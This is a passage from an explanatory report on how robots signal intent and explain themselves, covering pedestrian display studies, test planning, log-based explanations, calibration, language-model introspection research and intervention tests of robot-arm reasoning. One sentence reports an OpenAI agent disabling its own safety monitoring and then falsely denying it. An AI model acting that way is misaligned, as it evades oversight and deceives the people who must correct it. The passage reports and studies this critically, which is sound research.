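The 53 per cent is not directly comparable with the 36 per cent in Leeds, because Ye and colleagues did not ask people what they believed. They counted someone as misled if the person's waiting time and time spent looking at the dangerous lane both fell below thresholds taken from trials without the misleading display. Someone who glanced at the traffic and quickly judged it correctly could also be counted as misled.

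Safety margins also shrank, and that result doesn't depend on the criterion. With no displays, cars reached the crossing point in the near lane an average of 2.6 seconds after the pedestrian left it. With displays on one or both lanes, the averages ranged from 1.2 to 2.0 seconds. The researchers treated anything under 1.5 seconds as a serious conflict.

Serious conflicts in the near lane were more common among people who reported more trust in automated cars or their displays, and less common among people who said they knew more about the displays. These are correlations among 45 mostly postgraduate participants, and neither appeared in the far lane. But if they hold up, a company that tries to raise trust in its display could make pedestrians less safe.

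### Instruction, and the case for movement alone

Explaining a display seems to help people interpret it. In the underground car park, the Prius stopped and displayed a Japanese message meaning that it was not going to move. The 32 participants met it five times before getting an explanation and five times after. They strongly agreed that its behaviour was easy to predict in 43 per cent of trials before the explanation and 61 per cent after it. They strongly agreed that its intention was easy to understand in 54 per cent of trials before and 66 per cent after.

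Some of this improvement may come from practice, because the explained trials always came last. The message was also never false. Liu and colleagues argue that pedestrians should learn the limits of a display, but their instructions covered only when the message would appear, blink and go out. The participants in Leeds had also learned what the light meant, and more than a third still walked in front of the car.

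Teaching people what a signal means probably makes them rely on it more, which is good only when the signal is right. Kaleefathullah and colleagues recommend also teaching pedestrians that a display may be meant for somebody else. That seems sensible, but they didn't test whether it would keep anyone off the road, and most people who meet a delivery robot won't have had any instruction.

Some researchers think displays are mostly unnecessary because people already read vehicles by their movement. Colley and colleagues, who favour displays, accept that people generally read a car correctly when it is plainly approaching or going past. The Leeds results support this, since people almost always stayed out of the way of an unlit car that wasn't slowing. When the light was false, 34 of the 53 were off the road as the car passed, and the most likely reason is that they were watching the car.

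A car's movement is less clear when it starts to slow, because it could be yielding or only slowing as a precaution. In the car park, when a dummy driver waved participants across, they strongly agreed in 59 per cent of trials that the car's intention was easy to understand. The figure was 23 per cent without a driver or a display, and 54 per cent with the message displayed. These are ratings, not decisions, but they suggest movement alone leaves many people unsure.

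A display saves the most time if it comes on before the car brakes, and people in the Leeds early group did cross sooner than those in the late group. But a false signal is also most dangerous that early, because people can't yet check it against the car's movement. It is probably safest for the car to brake early and visibly, and for the display to confirm what people can already see. The Leeds experiment doesn't settle this, because in the failure trials the false light came on at the same distance for both groups.

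### A test plan with numbers

Suppose a company has a delivery robot that shows a green light when it gives way. Before collecting data, the company should define a dangerous misreading (here, a person predicting that the robot will wait when it is about to go) and set the highest rate it will accept, say 1 per cent.

If the true rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no dangerous misreadings in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5 per cent:

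*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

After 100 trials with no misreadings, the true misreading rate could therefore still be about 3 per cent. To show that it is below 1 per cent, the company needs about 300 trials with no misreadings, or more trials if anyone misreads the robot.

| Dangerous misreadings seen | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 per cent |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
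| 2 | 628 |

Only trials in which the robot does not give way count towards these totals, because misreading a robot that gives way is not dangerous. If it gives way in half of all trials, the company needs to run about 600 in total.

The trials must also be independent, and ten trials with the same person are not. If some people always misread the robot and everyone else never does, 300 trials with 30 people and no misreadings provide only as much evidence as 30 trials, and the true rate of misreading could be 9.5 per cent. The simplest solution is to recruit 300 people online and score one trial from each.

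Even a good robot can easily fail this test. If the true rate is 0.5 per cent, half the limit, the chance of 299 clean trials is only 22 per cent. The company should therefore plan to test at least 628 people, and fix the number in advance so that it can't stop when the results look good.

The tests above use only correct signals, so a second experiment, in virtual reality, should measure how many people follow a deliberately false one. Each of 100 new participants could have about 20 truthful encounters, then one in which the green light comes on but the robot drives ahead. In some of the truthful encounters, the robot should go first with no light, so that people have a reason to watch it. The false signal should come at a point participants can't predict, and the researchers should explain it to them afterwards.

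Only each person's first false signal should count towards the main result, because most bystanders who meet a false signal won't have seen one before. In Leeds, the share of people on the road fell from 36 per cent at the first failure to 9 per cent at the second. Half the participants should get no explanation of the light, since bystanders won't have had one either. If 36 of the 100 participants follow the false light, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 27 to 46 per cent, and it would be wider for each half of the sample.

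The company can then combine this result with the robot's error rate. If the light is wrong once in every 1,000 uses, and 36 per cent of people follow it when it is wrong, someone will step in front of a moving robot about once in every 2,800 uses. In a fleet that uses the light 10,000 times a day, this would happen three or four times a day. The company can reduce that number by making the light more reliable or by getting people to check the robot's movement, and it needs both measurements to know which is worth more effort.

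The company should next run trials with the real robot, at low speed and with an experimenter holding a stop button. These should include the pause and the question, to check that people predict the robot as well in person as on a screen. Finally, the company should observe the robot in the field and count how many passers-by look at the light at all, and how often the robot or a pedestrian has to stop suddenly. It can't treat 300 uneventful encounters on one pavement as 300 independent trials, because many will involve the same commuters.

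## Deciding which statements about its own state a robot can back up

Some of a robot's statements about itself are much easier to check than others, even when they are equally easy to understand. "My camera is off" is easy to check. "I'm 90 per cent sure I can carry that" and "I stopped to let you pass" take more work to check, and nobody knows how to check "That hurt". A designer should know what evidence would support a statement before letting the robot make it.

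| Kind of statement | Evidence it needs | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor and hardware facts ("My battery is at 40 per cent") | A recent reading, ideally confirmed by a second sensor | The reading is old or wrong, or the robot reports a command as if it were a result |
| Estimates ("I'm 90 per cent sure I can lift this") | A record of how often similar estimates came true | Overconfidence |
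| Reasons for past actions ("I stopped because the lift was full") | A record of what triggered the action, and grounds for thinking the robot would otherwise have acted differently | A plausible cause that played no part |
| Feelings and experiences ("That hurt") | No accepted test exists | The robot repeats what a person would say |

Even statements about hardware need care. When a controller orders a gripper to close, its log may record "gripper closed" even if there is no cup between the fingers. To back up the statement "I'm holding the cup", the robot needs a measurement, such as the width at which the fingers stopped. A robot arm's stated reasoning can also get this wrong, as in the cream cheese example.

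Some statements that sound like hardware facts are estimates. A robot that says "There is nobody behind me" is inferring this from a sensor that may have a blind spot, whereas its log can confirm the statement "My rear sensor detects nobody." Bystanders can't read the log, so a shutter over the lens gives them better evidence of whether a camera is recording than anything the robot says.

### Two answers to "Why did you stop?"

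Suppose the hospital robot carrying linen stops in a corridor as a nurse walks towards it, and she asks why. Its controller has logged these entries:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 14:02:07.30 | Person detected 3.8 m ahead |
| 14:02:07.31 | Front scanner: nearest object 0.42 m |
| 14:02:07.33 | Stop rule triggered: object closer than 0.50 m |
| 14:02:07.90 | Speed 0 |

A robot can explain why it stopped by filling in a template from its log: "I stopped because my front scanner detected something 0.42 metres away. I stop for anything closer than 0.5 metres." An engineer can trace every part of this explanation to a log entry. It doesn't name the object because the scanner measured only its distance.

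The other way is to give a language model the camera image and the nurse's question and let it answer freely. It might produce "I stopped to let you pass safely," which fits the scene but is false. In this example, the robot stopped because its scanner had picked up the corner of a sheet hanging from its own load. The nurse was still 3.8 metres away, and the robot would have stopped even in an empty corridor. If she believes the invented reason, she will walk past and leave the robot stuck. She may also expect it to give way next time. The first answer would have led her to look 42 centimetres in front of the scanner and find the sheet.

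In *HEXAR*, Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026) tested a similar contrast on a TIAGo robot running errands in a studio apartment. They set up 20 situations that might need explaining, for instance by blocking the robot's route or leaving it on its charger. They recorded 60 runs and asked three questions about each, which gave 180 explanations per method. One method gave all the logs to a single language model. Their own system, HEXAR, first picked the part of the robot that was responsible and then used an explainer built for that part. It explained speech timeouts with a fixed sentence, requests for human help with a causal model, and navigation with a language model that read filtered logs. A third method ran every explainer and had a language model merge the results.

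| Method | Gave the real cause | Included something false | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEXAR | 97% | 7% | 1.7 s |
| All explainers, merged | 92% | 32% | 10.1 s |
| One language model reading all logs | 73% | 28% | 7.9 s |

The merged answers can combine a true cause with an invented one. When the robot failed to fetch a coffee because it was charging, HEXAR gave only that reason. The merged answer included it too, but added that the robot's plan had been wrong because it skipped the kitchen. The plan was fine, but a listener has no way to tell which reason to believe.

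Three of the researchers marked the answers without knowing which method had produced them. The language model was small enough to run on a home graphics card, and a stronger one would probably make up less. The single model did about as well as HEXAR on the parts of the robot where HEXAR relied on a language model. It did worst on failed requests for human help, where HEXAR used a causal model. HEXAR's advantage therefore seems to come from narrowing down the evidence and, for complicated behaviour, from modelling its causes.

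HEXAR chose the wrong explainer for one of 180 questions. The robot then answered that it didn't have enough information, which was unhelpful but much better than confidently making up an answer.

### What the log has to contain

A log shows what happened before a robot stopped, but those events didn't always cause the stop. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) addresses this problem for robots that run on a *behaviour tree*, a branching set of checks and actions that the robot works through in a fixed order. The method turns the tree into a causal model and searches for changes that would have led to a different decision. In the paper's example, a robot ends a memory exercise because the user's frustration level is 0.8. If the level had been 0.7 or below, the robot would have repeated the sequence.

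The method was tested in simulation by changing one variable, waiting for the robot's behaviour to change and asking why. The change affected the robot's behaviour in 687 runs with randomly generated trees and 196 runs of the memory exercise, and the explanations included the altered variable every time. But the method often finds several explanations, with an average of about ten and as many as 37 in the memory exercise, so the robot still needs a way to choose which one to give. The method can also miss a cause if the engineers left a link out of the model.

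Explanations like these can accurately describe why the robot made a decision and still be wrong about the user. The frustration level of 0.8 is the robot's estimate, and the user may have been calm. "I ended the exercise because I estimated that you were frustrated" is accurate even if the user was calm, and it gives the user a chance to object.

How much a robot must store depends on the questions it has to answer. In *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026) separate questions about what a robot is doing, how it is doing it and why from questions about what it would have done in other circumstances. A robot can answer the first, simpler kind if it stores its goal, its plan and the conditions that trigger each action. To answer "Why did you do this instead of that?", it also needs a way to work out what it would have done in a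 different situation.

A language model can still help with the wording if a program checks the causes and numbers in its sentence against the log. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025) points out that the questions such a model can answer depend on the information available to it. Natural wording may also matter less than it seems, since the behaviour-tree paper cites a user study in which people found a language model's explanations less understandable and less trustworthy than templated ones.

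The system must also be unable to tamper with the log used to check it. In October 2026, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that an OpenAI software agent had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied it.

When a vision-language-action model controls the robot, it is hard to back up a stated reason for stopping, because the model has no stop rule to log. Unless someone runs an intervention test, the robot can truthfully tell the nurse only that it stopped and can't give a reason.

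### What "90 per cent sure" should mean

A robot's confidence is *calibrated* if its predictions come true as often as it says they will. For example, if it says it is 90 per cent sure it can carry a glass without dropping it, it should succeed about nine times in ten. A single attempt cannot show whether the robot is calibrated, because even a calibrated robot would drop the glass about one time in ten.

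Suppose a kitchen robot says before each of 100 attempts that it is 90 per cent sure it can move an item without dropping it, and it succeeds 70 times. It is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Its average Brier score, the measure used earlier for people's predictions, is

0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25

The robot would have scored the same by saying "50 per cent" every time, which would have told people nothing. Saying "70 per cent" every time would have earned a better score of 0.21 (lower is better).

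The simplest repair is to have the robot say "70 per cent" whenever its software calculates 90. That makes it calibrated on average, but it may still mislead people about particular items. Suppose that in 100 attempts it safely moved 48 of 50 mugs but only 22 of 50 wet glasses. Someone who hears "70 per cent" about a wet glass will let the robot try, though it drops more than half of them. Stating 96 per cent for mugs and 44 per cent for wet glasses would lower the average score to 0.14 and help people decide when to carry an item themselves. The company should check these figures on fresh attempts, since it chose them to fit the old ones.

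Ten attempts are too few to establish a robot's success rate. A robot that succeeds 90 per cent of the time will fail at least three times in about 7 per cent of ten-attempt runs. A record of past attempts also stops being good evidence when the company changes the gripper or sends the robot to a kitchen with different glasses. A language model can produce the words "90 per cent sure" without any such record, so the number should come from counted outcomes.

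### Whether language models can report on themselves

Engineers would need fewer logs if a language model could accurately report why it did something. Researchers have mostly tested this on chatbots and similar models, not on robots. The main difficulty is that these models have learned from human writing, including people's descriptions of their own thoughts, and their reports may imitate those descriptions. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini for a short poem about elephants and an account of how it wrote it. The account included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model had no means of doing.

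On one definition, a self-report is introspective if it is accurate and the internal state it describes helped to cause it. To test for that, a researcher needs to know something about the model's internal state that its input text doesn't reveal. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) did this by altering the *activations* (the numbers a network computes as it processes text) of Anthropic's Claude models. Lindsey recorded the pattern of activations for a word such as "dust", added that pattern while the model was answering an unrelated prompt, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought.

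At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the word in about 20 per cent of trials. An answer counted only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, so the model couldn't have inferred the injection from its own output. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. This success rate is poor, but the absence of false alarms means the answers depended on the injected pattern. The injections also didn't make the model answer "yes" to unrelated questions.

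Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to a robot explaining a past action. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally answered that the word was an accident. But if Lindsey had also injected the "bread" pattern into the model's activations before that point, it answered that it had meant to say the word. Its answer depended on its earlier internal state, as a true report of an intention should. But this also means that disturbing that state can make a model claim an action it didn't choose.

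The wording of the question strongly affects the answer. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a model's most likely answer was "no" whether or not the researchers had injected anything. When the prompt included an explanation of how a model might access its earlier states, the model reported 39.9 per cent of injections, and false alarms rose by only 0.6 per cent.

The experiment most relevant to reasons is in *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to make choices on behalf of 100 imaginary people, such as Macbeth buying a flat. Each person had random preferences about five features, such as a strong liking for low ceilings. The training examples showed the choices but not the preferences behind them. The researchers then used new choices to work out how much weight the models gave each feature, and in separate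 conversations they asked the models to report those weights.

The reported and actual weights had a correlation of 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. The untrained versions had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about flats can't explain the result. Further training on correct reports about other imaginary people raised the correlations to about 0.75. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspect. The models may have stored a description of each person's tastes alongside the tastes themselves, without examining anything when choosing. Even at 0.75, the reported weights explain only a little over half of the variation in the actual ones.

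### Real access or learned text

These results support the claim that some models have limited and unreliable access to some of their own states. The alternative explanation is that models mostly produce plausible text, perhaps prompted by a vague signal that something is odd.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found some evidence for both when they repeated Lindsey's test on two large open models with 821 concepts. One model, Qwen, reported an injection in up to 54 per cent of its usable answers, depending on where in the network they injected the concept, but it named the right concept in at most 14 per cent. About three-quarters of its 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". The model seemed to detect that something had happened and then guess a common, concrete word. Some of its reports probably came from a tendency to agree, since at one setting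 it also answered 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands.

A robot built on such a model might be right that something was wrong but invent the fault, for example by reporting "My left wheel is slipping" when the wheel was fine.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) question whether models that report injected thoughts are detecting the injection specifically. They added trials in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Two open models that had passed a version of Lindsey's test often reported these prompts as injected thoughts. The models couldn't tell the two apart even when given "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may detect only that something is unusual, but they don't claim to have shown that models lack introspection.

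They also argue that a simple rule could pass Lindsey's test by printing "my activations were altered" whenever some number crossed a threshold. This objection matters less to a robot maker, because a low-battery warning works the same way and nobody minds that it involves no self-awareness. But a threshold can only support a report that it was crossed, so the nurse couldn't learn from that report why the robot stopped.

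*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher success rate on an easier task. The researchers gave an open model, OLMo 3 32B, nine sentences, disturbed its activations during one of them and asked it which one. It chose correctly 89.6 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 11 per cent. Disturbing a slightly later layer cut this to 37.7 per cent. A simple classifier trained on the same activations reached 99.1 per cent, so an engineer with access to them could identify the sentence more reliably that way than by asking the model. The classifier got 37.2 per cent even on an untrained network with random weights, so the disturbance evidently leaves a trace that is easy to find. Rubin and colleagues therefore caution that reporting the disturbance need not imply that a model has broad access to its own processing.

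Changing the internal state in these experiments changed the models' self-reports, which doesn't fit the view that such reports only imitate human writing. But often only a small part of a report is grounded in the internal state, and a single answer can mix that part with invention. Lindsey warns that even when models identify the word correctly, their descriptions of what an injection felt like may be made up. According to *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), models' explanations of their decisions are often plausible but may be unrelated to the computation behind them.

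None of these experiments asked a robot to explain an ordinary action it had just taken. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best of the models Lindsey tested, so newer models may do better, but a robot maker would have to repeat the tests on its own model. Until then, a model's explanation of why the robot stopped can give an engineer a useful lead, but the robot shouldn't present it to the nurse as fact.

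### Claims of feeling

Reports of experience depend even more on the prompt. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, told seven models to keep focusing on their own focus and then asked about direct subjective experience. Depending on the model, 66 to 100 per cent of replies claimed such experience. Six of the models almost never claimed it after other prompts or with no prior prompt. The seventh, Claude 4 Opus, claimed it in every trial with no prior prompt.

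Berg and colleagues say that this is not direct evidence of consciousness. They also found that suppressing features linked to deception and role-play in a Llama model made such claims more common, which counts against the view that the claims are only role-play. Whatever the explanation, bystanders can learn very little about a robot from a claim whose frequency can go from 0 to 100 per cent when the prompt changes. Designers can usually replace such a claim with a statement that people can check. "My battery is at 8 per cent" is more useful than "I'm tired", and "My bumper detected a hard impact" can replace a claim of pain.

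### What people expect, and what designers tell the robot

People don't seem to expect robots to talk about their feelings. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, Kopecka and Such (2025) showed each of 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three household robots, ranging from a one-armed machine to one that looks almost human. Each person wrote the explanations they would expect the robot to give for ten actions, such as making coffee.

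Most of the 1,800 explanations implied some mental capacity, especially for the more human-looking robots. These capacities were usually perceiving, wanting and thinking, and rarely feeling or choosing. The researchers' categories were broad enough to include explanations that don't require a humanlike robot. "The fridge was empty" counted as perception, and "To keep the plant healthy" counted as a desire. A robot with a fridge camera and a watering schedule could back up both from its log. It could not do the same for "The robot was fed up of being inside", but few people expected an explanation like that.

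A talking robot's claims about itself also depend on its *prompt*, the written instructions that its language model receives before a conversation. *Why did My Robot Just Change Personality?* (Ashok, Babel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten recent studies of such robots. Nine of the prompts described the robot's identity and six described its task. None stated what the robot could sense or do, and none included an instruction to tell users that they were talking to a language model. If a prompt says only that the robot is a friendly hospital helper, the model may offer to open a door that the robot cannot open.

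Ashok and colleagues used this review to draw up an eight-part template covering the robot's identity, task, capability limits, transparency, handling of failures, privacy, adaptation to different users and ethical limits. For the linen robot, the capability part might read: "You have a camera and a scanner facing forwards. You cannot detect anyone behind you. You cannot open doors. You do not remember earlier conversations."

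A model may not follow the instructions in its prompt, and a prompt written once goes out of date if the camera later fails. It is safer for the robot's software to rewrite the part of the prompt that describes its capabilities, using a hardware check, each time the robot starts and whenever a component fails. The software can then answer questions about the battery, the camera or the last stop directly from the log, without using the language model.

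## Checking a robot arm's stated plan against its movements

A vision-language-action model has no stored goal to log, so the closest thing to a record of its plan is the reasoning that some of these models write out before the robot moves. Researchers can measure how often this text matches the movements that follow, or replace the text just before the model produces its movements and see whether the movements change.

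An arm can score perfectly on agreement and still fail the intervention test. Foutter and colleagues warn about this gap between consistent and faithful reasoning. Suppose the arm's stated plan is "pick up the soup" every time it picks up the soup, but the model chooses the soup from the camera image alone. The agreement rate is 100 per cent, yet changing the text to "pick up the butter" would not change the arm's movements.

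Much of the evidence on robot arms comes from a single model, described in *DeepThinkVLA* (Yin, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Every ten time steps, the model receives camera images and the instruction, generates a short paragraph word by word, and then computes the next ten movements all at once. The paragraph might give the stove's location and end with "Turn the knob on the stove." The model computes the movements from the images, the instruction and the text together, so the text can affect what the arm does, but the design doesn't guarantee that it will.

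Yin and colleagues first trained the model on demonstrations annotated with such text. They then had it practise in simulation, with a reward for completing the task and a small one for formatting the text correctly. Neither reward depended on whether the text was true.

### Counting the statements that the gripper followed

Karnik and colleagues used the 2-millimetre rule described earlier to calculate an agreement rate for DeepThinkVLA over 1,509 simulated episodes. About 81 per cent of the texts contained an intention to grasp or release something. The fingers moved in the stated direction after 9.0 per cent of these statements and in the opposite direction after 14.9 per cent. After the other 76.1 per cent, they moved 2 millimetres or less.

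These counts give very different agreement rates, depending on the calculation. The gripper followed 9.0 per cent of all the statements, but 37.5 per cent of those after which it moved. It did not contradict 85.1 per cent of all the statements, and a manufacturer might prefer to advertise that figure. An agreement rate means little unless the report also gives its denominator and the share of cases with no movement.

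A gripper that doesn't move may still be following the stated plan. The model generates new text every ten steps in tasks that allow up to 620 steps, so a plan to pick up a mug may appear in the text several times before the fingers reach the mug. A gripper that is already fully open can't open further, and one that has closed on a mug can't close much more. Counting all these cases as failures would make the model look worse than it is, but excluding them would hide any case where the gripper should have moved and didn't.

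Movement in the wrong direction is harder to excuse, and most of it followed statements about releasing. After those statements, the gripper closed 23.7 per cent of the time and opened 8.7 per cent of the time. The rule for counting contradictions was also lenient. For a release, Karnik and colleagues counted one only if the widest finger position during the burst of movement was more than 2 millimetres narrower than the position at the start.

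Some of these cases may only be a matter of timing. If the fingers are still closing on a cup when the model generates its next text, that text may already describe putting the cup down. The statement would then be early rather than false, but a person who read "release" and held out a hand would still be wrong about what the arm would do next.

Checking statements against a longer stretch of movement would help to separate early statements from false ones. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) used a model that generates a plan and then moves the arm until it generates another. They compared each plan with the physical outcome of that whole stretch, such as whether the arm picked up the soup or the cream cheese. On tasks like those in the smallest training set, all of the model's text plans were correct, and most failures came from movements that didn't carry them out.

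Their remedy is to generate ten candidate sequences of movements, simulate each one and ask another AI model, GPT-4o, whether the final image shows the plan fulfilled. The robot executes the first sequence that passes. This raised success by up to 15 percentage points over the other methods on new combinations of learned skills. It also gives the plan's text more influence over what the robot does. If someone changed "soup" to "butter" in the plan, GPT-4o would reject the sequences that ended with the soup, even if the word had no effect on the original model's output.

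The method needs a simulator that can run ahead of the real robot, and it can't help if all ten candidates are wrong. GPT-4o also sometimes misjudges fine contact between the gripper and an object.

### Better text, same success rate

Karnik and colleagues tried to correct DeepThinkVLA's text as the model generated it, without changing the model itself. Their method, TRUST, uses a second model that predicts from the camera images and the unfinished text whether the finished text will be correct. They trained this second model on 47,298 examples labelled by an AI judge. When the predicted chance of a correct text falls below a threshold, TRUST favours whichever of the ten most likely next words or word fragments raise that chance.

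Accuracy rose from 69.3 to 90.2 per cent for claims about whether the gripper was holding something, and from 68.8 to 85.9 per cent for claims about what to do next. It did not change significantly for claims about positions, which were already right 82 per cent of the time, or about which object was which, already right 94 per cent of the time. The starting figures may understate how accurate the text usually is, because the researchers built their dataset from scenes in which several samples of the model's text contradicted each other.

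Correcting the text did not improve the arm's success rate, which was 78.86 per cent with its own text and 78.26 per cent with the corrected text. The correction changed the outcome of 145 episodes, turning 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures, so the text did affect the arm's movements.

Even so, the agreement rate improved. The gripper now followed 14.0 per cent of the statements and contradicted 10.4 per cent, so among statements with movement the share followed rose from 37.5 to about 57 per cent. This could mean that the gripper had started to follow the text, or that TRUST had made the text a better description of what the gripper was going to do anyway. The share of statements with any movement barely changed, from 23.9 to 24.4 per cent, which fits the second explanation slightly better. The agreement rate isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, because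 it would rise in both cases.

### Replacing the text

Karnik and colleagues then ran the same 100 episodes with different texts in place of the model's own. Some texts were correct, and others had one kind of claim reversed, for example "is now holding" changed to "is now not holding", or "grasp" to "release". They also tried gibberish and no text.

| Text the model received | Task success | Change in points (95% interval) | Gripper commands that differed |
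|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | 86% | – | – |
| Correct text | 89% | +3 (−2 to 8) | 19.1% |
| Claims about the grip reversed | 87% | +1 (−4 to 6) | 26.7% |
| Objects misidentified | 87% | +1 (−5 to 7) | 25.8% |
| Positions reversed | 88% | +2 (−3 to 8) | 24.2% |
| Next action reversed | 91% | +5 (0 to 10) | 18.8% |
| Gibberish | 90% | +4 (−1 to 9) | 22.2% |
| None | 91% | +5 (0 to 10) | 18.6% |

None of the changes in success is statistically significant. With only 100 episodes, the test could easily miss a small effect, but it would have shown if the robot were carrying out the reversed text. An arm that released objects whenever it should have grasped them would fail almost every task that involves picking something up, whereas this arm succeeded 91 per cent of the time.

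The last column shows that the movements depended on the text in some way, though probably less than it suggests. Once a single movement differs, the arm is in a slightly different place, which alone can change later commands. More importantly, the changes bore no relation to the meaning of the edit. Reversing the next action, the edit most directly about the gripper, altered fewer gripper commands than gibberish did. No edit changed how far the gripper moved towards the target object by more than 1.3 millimetres on average.

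For these claims, then, DeepThinkVLA's text fails the intervention test, and correcting the text is no way to make the arm let go.

### A driving model that braked more

Karnik and colleagues also applied TRUST to a driving model, Alpamayo 1.5, with a different result. The share of correct texts rose from 75.9 to 90.0 per cent. A second, stricter AI judge found a similar improvement on a sample of 100 scenes, from 67.8 to 79.5 per cent.

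On 300 difficult simulated clips, the corrected model made 6,066 statements about braking or yielding, up from 2,701. The total slowing after those statements rose from 8.4 to 24.0 metres per second. Statements increased 2.2-fold and slowing 2.9-fold, so the car slowed somewhat more per statement. The size of this slowing is unclear. If the totals cover all 300 clips, the car slowed by only about 4 millimetres per second after each statement, but if they are averages per clip, it slowed by about 1.2 metres per second.

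The share of difficult clips with a collision fell from 15.3 to 10.7 per cent (from 46 clips to 32). Across all 888 clips, the fall was smaller, from 16.2 to 15.3 per cent, and not statistically significant. Both versions drove the same clips with the same unchanged driving model, so the difference on the difficult clips must come from the text.

In one clip, the car was approaching a yellow left-turn arrow, but the model's text was about the green light for traffic going straight on, and the model planned to keep going. When the researchers replaced this with text about the arrow, the model planned to slow towards a stop. The best of its six planned paths was then 2.02 metres from the recorded path on average, down from 8.83 metres.

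The driving model and the arm differ in task, design and training, so comparing them can't show why the driving model responded and the arm did not. The comparison also covers only what the car will do. Checking whether the car's stated reasons are the real ones requires other tests, such as erasing the hazard from the scene.

### A wrong instruction and a correct text

Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, tested the same arm model and found that its text could make a large difference. They used LIBERO-Goal, ten simulated tasks set in the same scene, with a stove, cabinet, bowl and wine bottle. All ten goals are possible in that scene, so the model can't determine from the camera image which one to pursue.

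The edit replaces each object's name with another's, so "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". The experiment ran 600 episodes in each of four conditions, with the edit applied to the instruction, the stated reasoning, both or neither.

| Instruction | Stated reasoning | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Generated normally | 97.3% |
| Correct | Objects swapped | 76.5% |
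| Objects swapped | Generated from the swapped instruction | 11.5% |
| Objects swapped | Correct | 59.3% |

The last two rows are the causal test. In both, the arm received the same wrong instruction and started from the same positions, but in the last row the researchers inserted the text that the model generates when it has the correct instruction and the current image. Success rose by 47.8 percentage points (95 per cent interval 31.7 to 63.8). It rose on all ten tasks, but very unevenly, from 3.3 to 90.0 per cent for turning on the stove and only from 0 to 10.0 per cent for putting the wine bottle on the rack.

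This result is much stronger evidence than an agreement rate. If the text only described actions the model had already selected, inserting a different text would have changed nothing. The improvement also can't have come from the images or the instruction, because only the inserted text still named the original goal.

However, the text does not fully control the arm. When the instruction was wrong but the text was correct, success was still 38.0 points lower than in the normal runs. Trinh and colleagues had predicted a gap of 5 to 15 points, and they report that prediction as falsified. Foutter and colleagues' strictest definition of faithfulness requires every influence on the action to pass through the stated reasoning. A model that met this definition would have been unaffected by the wrong instruction and done as well as in the normal runs.

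Some of the gap may have other causes. Two conflicting texts could disrupt the model's output in a way that neither would alone. Inserting the text also duplicated the markers that open and close the reasoning, and the researchers checked the effect of inserting text on only one movement at one moment. These problems could change the size of the result, but the extra markers contain no instruction that would make the arm turn on a stove.

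Trinh and colleagues also did not run the wrong instruction with an empty text, so part of the 47.8 points could come from removing the wrong text instead of supplying the right one. That part is probably small, since an arm with no correct text would have had to guess among ten tasks. A more serious limit is that most of the swapped names referred to objects missing from the scene, so the correct text often conflicted with an instruction that the arm couldn't carry out. The correct text might help less when the arm can carry out the wrong instruction.

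Five recorded episodes of the stove task, in which the instruction was correct and only the text was wrong, suggest that this matters. In three, the text named a basket, a moka pot or milk, none of which was there, and the arm still turned on the stove. In the other two, the text named the cream cheese, which was on the table, and in one case ended with "Turn the knob on the cream cheese." Both times the arm acted on the cream cheese and did not turn on the stove.

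Models also differ in how much their stated reasoning affects their movements. Trinh and colleagues describe an experiment by another group that paired a model's stated reasoning with an instruction for a different task. One arm policy, GraspVLA, completed the task described in its reasoning in 94.2 per cent of trials and never completed the instructed task. They also cite the first work on this kind of reasoning for robots, in which using human feedback to rewrite a policy's reasoning raised success on its hardest tasks from 32 to 80 per cent. Someone could also tamper with text that steers a robot.

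### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Karnik and colleagues found that wrong text did no detectable harm, while Trinh and colleagues found that it lowered performance by 20.8 points even when the instruction was correct. One reason is that most of Karnik's edits changed text about the grip, the next action or positions, whereas Trinh's changed the names of all the objects. Karnik and colleagues cite earlier work by Trinh's group in which the arm responded to object names but not to spatial terms or the order of the steps. DeepThinkVLA's text seems to influence which object the arm goes for much more than how the fingers move once it gets there.

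The other reason is that the arm can often work out its task without the text. Trinh and colleagues had earlier swapped the object names in the text across all four groups of LIBERO tasks, and Yin and colleagues had replaced the text with random content, both while keeping the instruction correct. The table shows how many percentage points the success rate fell after each change.

| Task group | What the model needs language for | Cost of swapped objects | Cost of random text |
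|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The goal itself, since all ten tasks share a scene | 19.3 | 36.6 |
| Spatial | Which of two identical bowls to move | 6.2 | 2.8 |
| Long | Very little, since most scenes have only one task | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| Object | Which object to put in the basket, though each scene has only one task | 3.2 | 1.2 |

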